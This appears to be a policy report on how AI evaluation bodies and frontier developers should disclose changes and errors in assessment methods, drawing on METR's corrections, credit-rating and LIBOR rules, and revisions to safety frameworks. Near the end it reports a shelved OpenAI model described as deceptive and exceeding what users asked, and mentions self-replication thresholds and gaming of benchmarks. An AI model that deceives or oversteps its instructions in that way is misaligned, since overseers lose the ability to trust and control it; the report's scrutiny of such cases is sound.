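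Assessors could make results partly comparable across versions by keeping a small, permanent set of models with downloadable weights, from weak to strong, and running every version of a test on them. These models can't stand in for the best commercial models at the top of the scale, so assessors would also need developers to keep retired commercial models available for testing. That could be a condition of taking part in an index. Even a saved model may not run as it used to, since an old model in new test software is in effect a slightly different system.

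Assessors have the most control over when they compare versions. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it will need another version with much longer tasks. Only models whose horizons the current tasks still measure well can connect the two versions. If METR waits until developers have withdrawn those models, it will have to join the next trend to the present one by assumption, as it did with GPT-2.

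## How a change or an error should be disclosed

Users can allow for a change of method only if someone tells them about it clearly. For the seven models with both old and new time horizons from METR, the average change in January was a 4% rise, but one model's time horizon fell by 57% and another's rose by 55%. METR published every figure. A notice that gave only the average would have been accurate, but it would not have shown users how much each model's estimate had changed.

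### What a change notice contains

A change notice should put the old wording next to the new. A programmer who sees "60 seconds" beside "300 seconds" knows exactly what to adjust, but would learn almost nothing from "We improved our scoring." If the change is in software, the notice can link to the altered lines of code instead.

The reason given for a change should be specific enough for a reader to dispute. "To improve quality" is too vague to disprove. If the reason is "Our reviewers found mistakes in 12 of the 200 answer keys", a reader who doubts it can ask to see those 12 keys.

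The notice should also name the people who decided, give the vote, and list their conflicts of interest, including those of anyone who stepped aside. It should give the date of the decision as well as the effective date, because readers may want to check what the committee knew when it voted. If the committee voted to drop a test two days after a prominent model did badly on it, people will reasonably ask whether the result influenced the vote.

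The most useful part of the notice is the expected effect on existing results. It is usually also the most work, since a body that has changed its tasks needs a bridge study to estimate the effect. The notice should give the typical and largest shifts and name every system that starts or stops passing. It should also list the results that assessors will redo, with a deadline, and explain how they will label the rest. It should link to the old version of the method so that readers don't have to keep their own copies.

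A correction also needs to include who found the mistake and when it began. A buyer who relied on a score in October needs the start date to know whether that score was wrong.

### Notice before the change, and notice after it

A body should normally announce a revision in advance and ask for comments, because the old method still works and nobody suffers from a few weeks' delay. A correction is different. If a body knows that its scores are wrong and spends a month consulting about it, it misleads users for another month. It should publish the mistake at once, mark the affected results, and consult afterwards only if there is more than one reasonable repair. (Some laws accept notice after the fact even for revisions. California gives large AI developers 30 days after a material change to their safety frameworks to publish the change and justify it.)

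A body may be tempted to call a revision a correction to avoid the consultation. One test is to compare what the body did with the rules it had published. If the two differ, the body made a mistake, and fixing it is a correction. If they match and the committee now prefers a different rule, the change is a revision, even if the committee feels strongly that the old rule was wrong.

### Credit ratings

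Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to pay, and many investors have rules about which grades they may hold. In early 2007 an analyst at Moody's found a coding mistake in the model it used to rate constant proportion debt obligations, which were complicated bets on companies' credit. The mistake had inflated the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 steps on the rating scale. Moody's fixed the code, but a rating committee voted not to downgrade the notes already rated, partly out of concern for the agency's reputation. The *Financial Times* revealed the mistake in May 2008. The SEC published a report on the episode in 2010 but did not bring a fraud case, because it was unsure it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

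American and European rules now both cover how credit rating agencies disclose changes and errors in their methods. The SEC's Rule 17g-8, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), applies to agencies registered with the SEC. The EU's equivalent is *Article 8* of its credit rating regulation, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies.

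| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on a material change | The agency must consider it when designing its controls | Compulsory, for one month |
| What the agency publishes | The change, the reason, and the likelihood that current ratings will change | The change, detailed reasons and implications, the comments, the date of application, and the likely scope of affected ratings |
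| Existing ratings | The agency applies the change consistently to all current ratings it covers | The agency reviews affected ratings within six months, keeps them under observation meanwhile, and re-rates them if the change affects them |
| Errors | Prompt public notice of a significant error that may change current ratings | Immediate notice to ESMA and the affected borrowers; public notice if the error affects ratings; then the same review and re-rating |

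The European rule is stricter on almost every point. An EU agency also has to announce the likely scope of the change through the same channel it used to distribute the ratings, so an investor who received a rating by email should learn of the change by email too. The American rule requires policies "reasonably designed to ensure" these results, which gives an agency some protection if it had sound procedures and somebody failed to follow them.

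The American rule has three requirements that AI assessors could copy directly. A rating agency's board, or a similar body, has to approve its methods, including the models and data behind them. The agency has to disclose which version of a method it used for a rating. And if it discovers that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, it must promptly publish either a revised rating or a confirmation of the old one. If it hasn't done so within 15 days, it has to put the rating on watch and give the conflict as the reason.

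An AI assessor should probably set a shorter deadline than the European six months, since version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index lasted only five months. Observation is worth copying whatever the deadline, because it lets a body warn users that a result may be wrong before it has worked out the right one.

Agencies write these duties into their procedures. Those of CI Ratings (2026), a small international agency, closely match the European steps for review and re-rating. CI Ratings also posts notices of errors that affect its ratings on a public page and keeps each one there for at least 12 months. That minimum is rather short, since a bond can last 30 years. An AI benchmark result can also stay in other people's papers and charts for years, so a permanent list of errors would be better.

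### Penalties, and whether ratings got better

Regulators have punished rating agencies for the faults that such rules address. In January 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million to settle several cases. In one, the agency had told investors that it used one calculation to judge whether commercial properties earned enough to cover their loans, but used another to rate six deals in 2011. In another, it had replaced a published assumption for monitoring older mortgage bonds with a less conservative one, without following its own procedure for changing its criteria.

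In 2018 Moody's paid $15 million over weak internal controls on its mortgage models. It had corrected more than 650 ratings, on bonds worth over $49 billion, partly because of errors in those models. ESMA fined two Moody's companies a total of €1.24 million in 2017, partly because they had not properly disclosed the methods behind ratings of bodies such as the European Union.

These cases show that an undisclosed change can be expensive, although the first fine came more than three years after the ratings in question. They are weak evidence about accuracy, because an agency could publish every change on time and still have a poor model. The SEC staff's examinations mostly test agencies' compliance with duties such as keeping proper records and an effective internal control structure.

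*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) studied American corporate bonds before and after the 2010 law that led to Rule 17g-8. It found no sign that ratings had become more accurate or informative. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves. But the study's data end before the rule took effect in 2015, and the law also exposed agencies to more lawsuits, which may explain their caution better than disclosure does. Nobody has shown that publishing changes to a rating method makes the ratings better, so the case for disclosure has to rest on what users can do with the information.

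### LIBOR and financial benchmarks

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow. Mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars were tied to it. Traders at several banks asked colleagues to submit estimates that would make the traders' positions more profitable, and during the financial crisis some banks submitted low figures to look healthier. Authorities had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total by February 2013, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators.

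The banks falsified their estimates and didn't need to alter the formula, so a change notice would not have exposed the fraud. IOSCO concluded that vague methods and weak oversight had made this kind of abuse easier, and wrote 19 principles that cover methods as well as data. Under Principle 12, which covers changes, the organisation that runs a benchmark (the administrator) should define in advance what counts as a material change. When it proposes one, it should publish its reasons, specify exactly what will change and when, and give users enough time to analyse the effect and comment. It should then publish summaries of the comments and of its replies.

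Under other principles, an administrator should explain in its published method how it handles error reports and when it will revise a published figure. It should also keep records for five years, including any departure from its usual procedure and the identity of everyone who helped produce a figure. Outsiders had no such records for the World Bank's ranking.

IOSCO also wanted administrators to encourage users to write a fallback into their contracts in case a benchmark changes or ends, and to consider running an old benchmark alongside its replacement for a time. When LIBOR was about to end, many contracts had no workable fallback, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law to supply one. For three-month dollar loans, the usual replacement was a different rate plus a fixed 0.26161 percentage points, to account for the typical gap between that rate and LIBOR. A hospital that signs a contract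 requiring a minimum score on an AI index should likewise specify what will happen if the index changes.

IOSCO's principles are voluntary, and IOSCO asks benchmark administrators to publish each year how far they comply and to explain any departures. When IOSCO reviewed a sample of administrators, it found "significant market reaction", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2015). This is evidence that administrators paid attention to the principles, but it doesn't show that their benchmarks improved.

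The EU put similar duties into law. ESMA's *Article 13*, part of the EU Benchmarks Regulation, requires an administrator to have a procedure for consulting on material changes, with advance notice and a clear timetable, and to make the comments and its answers accessible. Supplementary rules, reproduced in the handbook of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, also call for the administrator to disclose how it will assess a proposed change's impact. But the administrator writes its own definition of "material", which it must publish, and a narrow definition would let it avoid most of the consultation.

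These duties originally covered benchmarks of every size. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) narrowed them because of the "disproportionate" burden on administrators of smaller benchmarks. Since 1 January 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Regulation (EU) 2025/914 amending the BMR*, 2025), most of the law has applied only to critical and significant benchmarks and to two kinds of climate benchmark. A benchmark normally counts as significant if financial products worth at least €50 billion depend on it. National regulators can add a smaller one if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious damage, and an administrator whose benchmarks are used for €20 billion of such products can ask to be covered. The consultation duty still applies to the benchmarks that remain covered.

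The requirements for AI tests could also depend on how much each test is used. A university group whose test appears in a few papers might only need to keep a dated log, while a body whose score appears in laws or large contracts should hold a full consultation. Money is a poor measure of how much a safety test is used, so regulators would need another measure, such as the number of release decisions that depend on the test.

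In 2021, S&P Dow Jones Indices paid $9 million to settle a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over an undisclosed feature of an index that determined the value of some investment products. The feature, called "Auto Hold", repeated the previous figure whenever the index moved too far. On 5 February 2018, a related and widely followed measure of expected stock market volatility more than doubled, and for parts of an hour that afternoon investors saw out-of-date figures for S&P's index. The company probably intended the feature as a sensible protection against bad data, but investors couldn't allow for it because they hadn't been told about it.

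### METR's regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR added one line to the log on its results page: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Barry (2026) explained the mistake on METR's website on 20 March, in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

In METR's formula for time horizons, the software should have chosen the values of *h* (the horizon) and *β* (the steepness of the curve) that made the observed results most likely. Instead, it maximised

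10 × (fit to the results) − *β*²

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians call this regularisation, and often use it deliberately to stop a formula from following random noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too flat.

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and METR has plenty of data around that length but little on very long tasks. With a *β* of 0.6, a curve through that point falls to 50% at about 10.1 hours. With a *β* of 0.55, the curve is flatter and falls to 50% at about 12.4 hours. The estimated horizon is 23% longer, although the model has not completed any more tasks. For a weak model that succeeds on only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from 6.0 minutes to 4.8. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the gap between old and new models, which is what most people use METR's chart to see.

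METR fixed the error by raising the 10 in the formula to 100,000, so that the penalty no longer matters. It could refit the curves to existing results without running the models again. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model by this measure at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes. If it fell by the full 20%, the earlier figure was about 15 hours. The correction also tended to raise the horizons at 80% reliability, with a larger effect on older models.

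| What the notice should contain | Results page, 3 March | Barry's post, 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new method | No | Both formulas |
| Reason | The word "mistake" | How the penalty distorted the curves |
| Who found it and who decided | No | No |
| Dates | Date of the correction | Date of the correction, but not when the mistake began |
| Effect on results | No figures | Up to 20% for recent models, with a chart of all models |
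| Results redone | Not listed | Old and new estimates in the chart |
| Old version | Public code and data, but the same label, "Time Horizon 1.1" | The old setting, so outsiders can recreate the old figures |

Barry's post is a good notice, and in some ways goes further than the list requires. But it came 17 days after the correction. METR was right to fix the scores before it had written a full explanation, and it also announced the correction on X, to which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links. Somebody who looked only at the results page, however, learned that the figures had been wrong without learning by how much or in which direction. METR could have fixed this with a slightly longer entry:

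> 3 March 2026, version 1.2. We removed a penalty that had made recent models look too capable from our curve fitting, and refitted every model. The 50% horizons of recent models fall by up to 20%, and those of older models change less. The old figures remain available under version 1.1.

The new label matters because someone who quotes "Time Horizon 1.1" could now mean either set of figures. Other organisations also reuse the figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its data directly from METR, and a version number would help its readers check whether their copy includes the correction.

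People can misreport even a clear notice. MindStudio, a software company, reported on its blog that the penalty had made the horizons too short. It had made them too long, as Barry had written in the opening paragraph. METR can't prevent such errors, but anyone can settle the argument quickly if the results page itself includes the direction and size of the effect.

Barry's other calculations make it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Leaving out the public tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Some reasonable alternative curves would reduce recent models' horizons by up to 35%. These effects are larger than the mistake's, yet METR has not changed either choice and doesn't need to call either one an error.

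METR treated the penalty as a mistake because it pulled every slope towards zero without good justification. Giving all models the same slope is different, because Barry found that this predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own slope. If METR adopts that approach, it will be a revision, with time for comments beforehand, even though the change in the software might be just as small.

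### When a change is material

One test would be to call a change material if it moves a result by more than the stated margin of error. METR's correction, a 20% fall, would not qualify. METR (2026) explained in January that its error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so the fall is well within them.

This test is far too lenient. A margin of error describes chance variation, such as which tasks happened to be in the collection, but a mistake in the method also pushes the results in a particular direction. The table shows how often a 95% interval still contains the right value after such a shift, assuming the chance errors follow the usual bell curve.

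| Size of the shift | Intervals that contain the right value |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| A quarter of the margin | 92% |
| Half the margin | 83% |
| The whole margin | 50% |

If a body waited for a shift as large as its margin of error before publishing a notice, its "95%" intervals would by then be wrong half the time. The rule would also be most lenient for the least precise tests. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. With margins that wide, hardly any change would require a notice.

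A quarter of the margin is a more sensible limit. It is still a convention, but it keeps the effect on the intervals small. On a logarithmic scale, which suits time horizons, a 20% fall is about a third the size of a change by a factor of two. METR's largest corrections were therefore material under this stricter test, as was Artificial Analysis's patch in August.

A change that turns a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass, should also count as material, however small it is. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of at least 12 hours, METR's correction would leave Claude Opus 4.6 one minute short. Accountants have a similar rule. Many used to ignore misstatements of less than 5%, until the SEC's staff warned in 1999 that a smaller one can still matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

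Changes of rank are harder to use as a test, because in an index of 100 models, many nearly tied, almost any repair will make two models around 60th place swap. A body could limit the test to the top places, or to pairs of systems it had previously described as different. It should also compare each new version with the last one it announced to users, because ten changes of 0.3 points could add up to three points without any one of them exceeding the limit.

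The body has to write these limits down before it knows what a change will do. Otherwise it can decide that a change is immaterial because announcing it would be embarrassing.

### Three objections to disclosure

Advance notice gives developers time to prepare for a new test. Even published results alone create this risk. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's public data to show that only six tasks in the version current at the time took people between two and four hours, and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests. If developers were told in January that a March version would have many more of these tasks, they would have two months to train for them.

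Users need notice of a change for the same reason as developers, even though some people may exploit it. Investors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a company is about to join a major share index, traders buy its shares before the funds that follow the index have to. Index providers still announce the change in advance, because the funds couldn't follow an index that changed without warning. An AI body can reduce the damage by announcing the subject, the weights and the date while keeping the new questions secret. It can make an exception for loopholes that have inflated models' scores. It should mark the affected scores immediately, but close the loophole before publishing the details.

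People will probably ignore frequent notices, as some critics worry. A buyer who follows five indexes that change as often as Artificial Analysis's would have dozens of notices to read each year. This is a good reason to have a materiality test. Small repairs can go in a dated log that only specialists read, and users should get a direct message only when a result they rely on may change. The body can also put a short warning next to the score, where people will see it without subscribing to anything.

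The last objection is that a body that admits mistakes will lose authority, while a careless rival that admits none will look more reliable. Moody's committee reasoned similarly in 2007, and the newspaper story harmed its reputation far more than a correction would have. Evidence from science also suggests that it matters who reports the mistake. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after a retraction, citations to the researchers' earlier papers fell by about 7% a year compared with similar papers, but not when the researchers had reported the error themselves.

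Retractions differ somewhat from corrections to a test, and the mistakes that researchers admit may have been more innocent to begin with. A body that publishes a correction every week will also lose credibility, and should, because its checks are poor. But concealing a mistake works only if nobody else finds it, and a body that publishes its code and data can't count on that.

### A model notice

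The following notice is for an invented test of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the test's rules, a developer must add stronger safeguards if a model completes at least half of the tasks.

| Cyberattack Test: change from version 2.3 to version 3.0 | |
|---|---|
| Summary | Models get a larger budget, so most scores will rise. Do not compare scores under 3.0 with scores under 2.3. |
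| Old text | "Each attempt may use up to 10 million tokens." |
| New text | "Each attempt may use up to 50 million tokens." |
| Reason | Five of the six models we tested were still making progress when they reached the old limit, so version 2.3 understated what they can do. |
| Decision | The committee voted 7 to 1 on 12 January 2027. Its reasons and the dissent are on our website. One member advises the developer of Model F and took no part. |
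| Consultation | We published a draft on 2 November 2026. We received 14 comments by 30 November and have published them with our replies. |
| Effective date | All tests that start on or after 1 March 2027. |
| Effect on results | We ran six models under both versions. Scores rose by 2 to 15 percentage points, with a median of 8. Model D rose from 44% to 53% and Model E from 46% to 58%, so both now require stronger safeguards. The order of the six models did not change. |
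| Results we will redo | Every model released since 1 July 2026, by 30 April 2027. Older results will keep the label "2.3". |
| Old version | Version 2.3 will stay on our website permanently. We will also run it on new models until 31 August 2027, for users whose contracts refer to it. |
| Questions and errors | Write to the secretary. We will publish any error that could change a result within two working days of confirming it. |

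The notice is about 300 words long, and most of the work behind it went into the bridge study. The committee has named Models D and E ahead of 1 March, so their developers have seven weeks to strengthen their safeguards. In the meantime, anybody who uses either model knows that its score under version 2.3 was too reassuring.

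## When the company being assessed writes the method

The committee that runs the invented Cyberattack Test gains nothing if Model D passes, but real decisions to release a frontier model mostly depend on rules that the developer wrote. The developer publishes these rules in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for, how it will test for them, the thresholds, and the safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold. A safety framework is therefore an assessment method with pass marks, and the developer being assessed can rewrite it.

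Developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company that edits its framework may now also be changing its legal duties.

### How the frameworks have changed

| Framework | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 2023 | Set safety levels with required controls, and promised to pause if the controls weren't ready |
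| | 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; tested less often |
| | 2.1, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; split the threshold for AI research in two |
| | 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the list of thieves that its security has to stop |
| | 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry; added regular Risk Reports |
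| | 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefined two thresholds, one of them twice; changed the rules on outside review and redactions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 2023 | Graded four kinds of risk on four levels |
| | 2, April 2025 | Cut these to three kinds and two levels, "High" and "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 2024 | Set "critical capability levels" for four kinds of risk |
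| | 2.0, February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each; addressed deceptive models |
| | 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some internal uses |

Anthropic keeps the best public record of the three. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). Every version has a date, and most of the recent ones come with a "redline", a copy that marks each deleted and inserted word. But the page has no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite. Although a redline of a rewrite would be hard to read, without one readers had to work out for themselves which promises had been removed.

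### Three changes and their timing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's original promise about dangerous models. Version 3.4 (2026) has the wording that replaced it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the main change at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Release a model only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "Not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
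| New rule | Release a "High" model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Carry out the company's own plans; stricter steps are advice that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Stated reason | Safety will depend more on real-world safeguards | The main danger comes from many users, not from a few thieves | A developer that pauses alone may leave less careful rivals in front |
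| Timing | Three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High | Eight days before Anthropic first applied this security standard | Two weeks after Anthropic reported that a threshold was getting hard to rule out |

OpenAI's change is easy to exaggerate. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that limit applied after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if it judged the safeguards good enough. The new rule sets no risk rating that a model must meet after safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that the safeguards have no required level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Two months before the change, OpenAI had warned that its models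 were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons.

Anthropic's reason for excluding more insiders from the requirement is plausible. It argued that someone building a weapon is more likely to trick a model with safeguards than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one. But this was equally true in October 2024, when Anthropic last revised the standard, and the company narrowed the requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it.

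The February 2026 rewrite was the largest of the three changes, although the old promise already had an exception. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without them. All three companies' frameworks now make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research show how hard it is to judge such revisions from outside. In March 2025 the company had two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,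 models had saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold, though a separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger. The threshold for automated research now requires either AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. After readers of version 3.0 asked what had to double, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall rate of improvement in AI, not researchers' productivity.

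This makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. To double the rate, developers would have to fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 81/3, or 27, to cross the threshold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so AI could double the pace of research on algorithms without crossing it.

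Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the doubling must be relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was constant or slowing.

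This is a coherent definition of runaway progress, but Anthropic adopted it only one week before 15 July, the date as of which its next Risk Report assessed its models. That report, published in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

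Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the margin of error in METR's estimate from benchmark scores was far wider than that difference. The outcome therefore depended on judgment and on the exact wording, both of which Anthropic controlled. Cotra (2026) read METR's later assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence.

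On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this for a good reason: benchmarks show an acceleration only after it has happened. But Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts that METR saw, so outsiders can't check them.

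Anthropic made the declaration in an amended prospectus for investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus is an odd place to put the result of a safety assessment, although American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in one, so this disclosure has more legal force than most safety documents.

Crossing the threshold also required less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. In version 3.4, that standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, record all critical AI development, use AI to search the records for problems, and publish its progress subject to outside review.

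### Were the companies learning or backing out?

In their defence, the companies say they had to guess the first thresholds before they had evidence, and that some guesses were poor. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet calculate the safety margin it had promised to leave below each threshold. A company that could not fix such mistakes would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

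Critics reply that companies loosen their commitments when those commitments start to constrain them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked the promised safety margin. In the version of its policy published that month, it extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with rough estimates. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting them, but a company that can extend a deadline after missing it is not under much discipline.

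The timing of revisions doesn't show whether they are honest or self-serving. Both kinds would cluster around thresholds, because a company is most likely to discover that a threshold is badly drawn when a model approaches it. The direction of the changes is better evidence, and it is mixed. Anthropic has strengthened some of its reporting duties, for example by requiring itself to disclose every redaction and by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, demand an external review. OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened what they promise to do about a dangerous model. This pattern suggests that the companies accept scrutiny more readily than rules that could stop them.

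Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, because if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This justifies changing what happens after a model crosses a threshold, but not moving the threshold. A company could announce that its model had crossed the threshold and explain why it was releasing it anyway. Version 3 comes fairly close to this. Anthropic commits to acknowledging a high risk even when its rivals' models pose a similar one, and the board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on that comparison.

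### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

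| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A material modification | A material modification | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Recipient | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, which sees the full text; the public gets a summary if the risks require one |
| Reasons | A justification | A justification | A changelog with how and why, a version number and the date |
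| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, 600 times California's. The Code is also better on disclosure to regulators, because they do not have to argue about whether a change is material. California's law is better for the public, because it guarantees that they see the new framework and the reasons for it.

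None of the three requires a company to consult anyone before changing a threshold, as a European credit rating agency must, or to reassess existing models afterwards. California's deadline for publishing a change also runs from the date of the change, so a developer could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, which might reveal the change. Anthropic goes further than the law here by promising to publish each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect.

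A less obvious weakness is that the document people read may not be the one the law covers. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework where its definitions differ from the law's. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European Code, and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the law covers only the compliance documents, a company could drop a voluntary promise without having to justify it to the public.

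The best-known dispute so far concerns compliance with a framework, not a change to one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said its wording was ambiguous. The state's attorney general would not comment on any investigation. As far as public reports show, no developer had paid a penalty over a framework by early December.

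OpenAI was interpreting its own rule after it had tested the model. It may have intended that reading all along, but an outside committee with no stake in the answer could have settled the question, much as the accounting board's interpretations committee does.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that a company will apply its own standards when this is expensive. The launch was due in October 2026, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was likely to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI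 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Outsiders could verify that the model wasn't released, but they can't check the reason from Jain's description. They would need to know which tests the model failed, what the limits were, when OpenAI set them and how far short the model fell. The published framework is not much help, because it has no capability threshold for deception. Its three categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and deception matters mainly as a reason for extra safeguards.

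There is no sign that OpenAI had a hidden commercial motive, and it probably would not abandon a flagship model weeks before launch just to look responsible. But the public learned of the decision from the *Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. One refusal is also weak evidence about the models a company releases, because it could reject a model that failed badly and still release several that narrowly failed.

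In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It had either improved enough to meet the same standard or faced a different one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, says stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests the standard had not become easier. Outsiders could confirm this with a dated version of the alignment tests and both models' scores.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not specify safeguards for models that reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold, and it required the company to halt development of any such model until it had specified them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that the first Astra model might be Critical. It confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI therefore probably had to finish writing the standard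 with a particular model and launch in mind.

### What an outside body would add and lose

Most of the industry's proposals would let outsiders apply or check a method without giving them control over it. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations has useful advice on budgets, test software and reward hacking, but an assessor could follow all of it and still have no say over the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report treats outside assessment as a complement to the companies' own work. OpenAI has since gone further in practice. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

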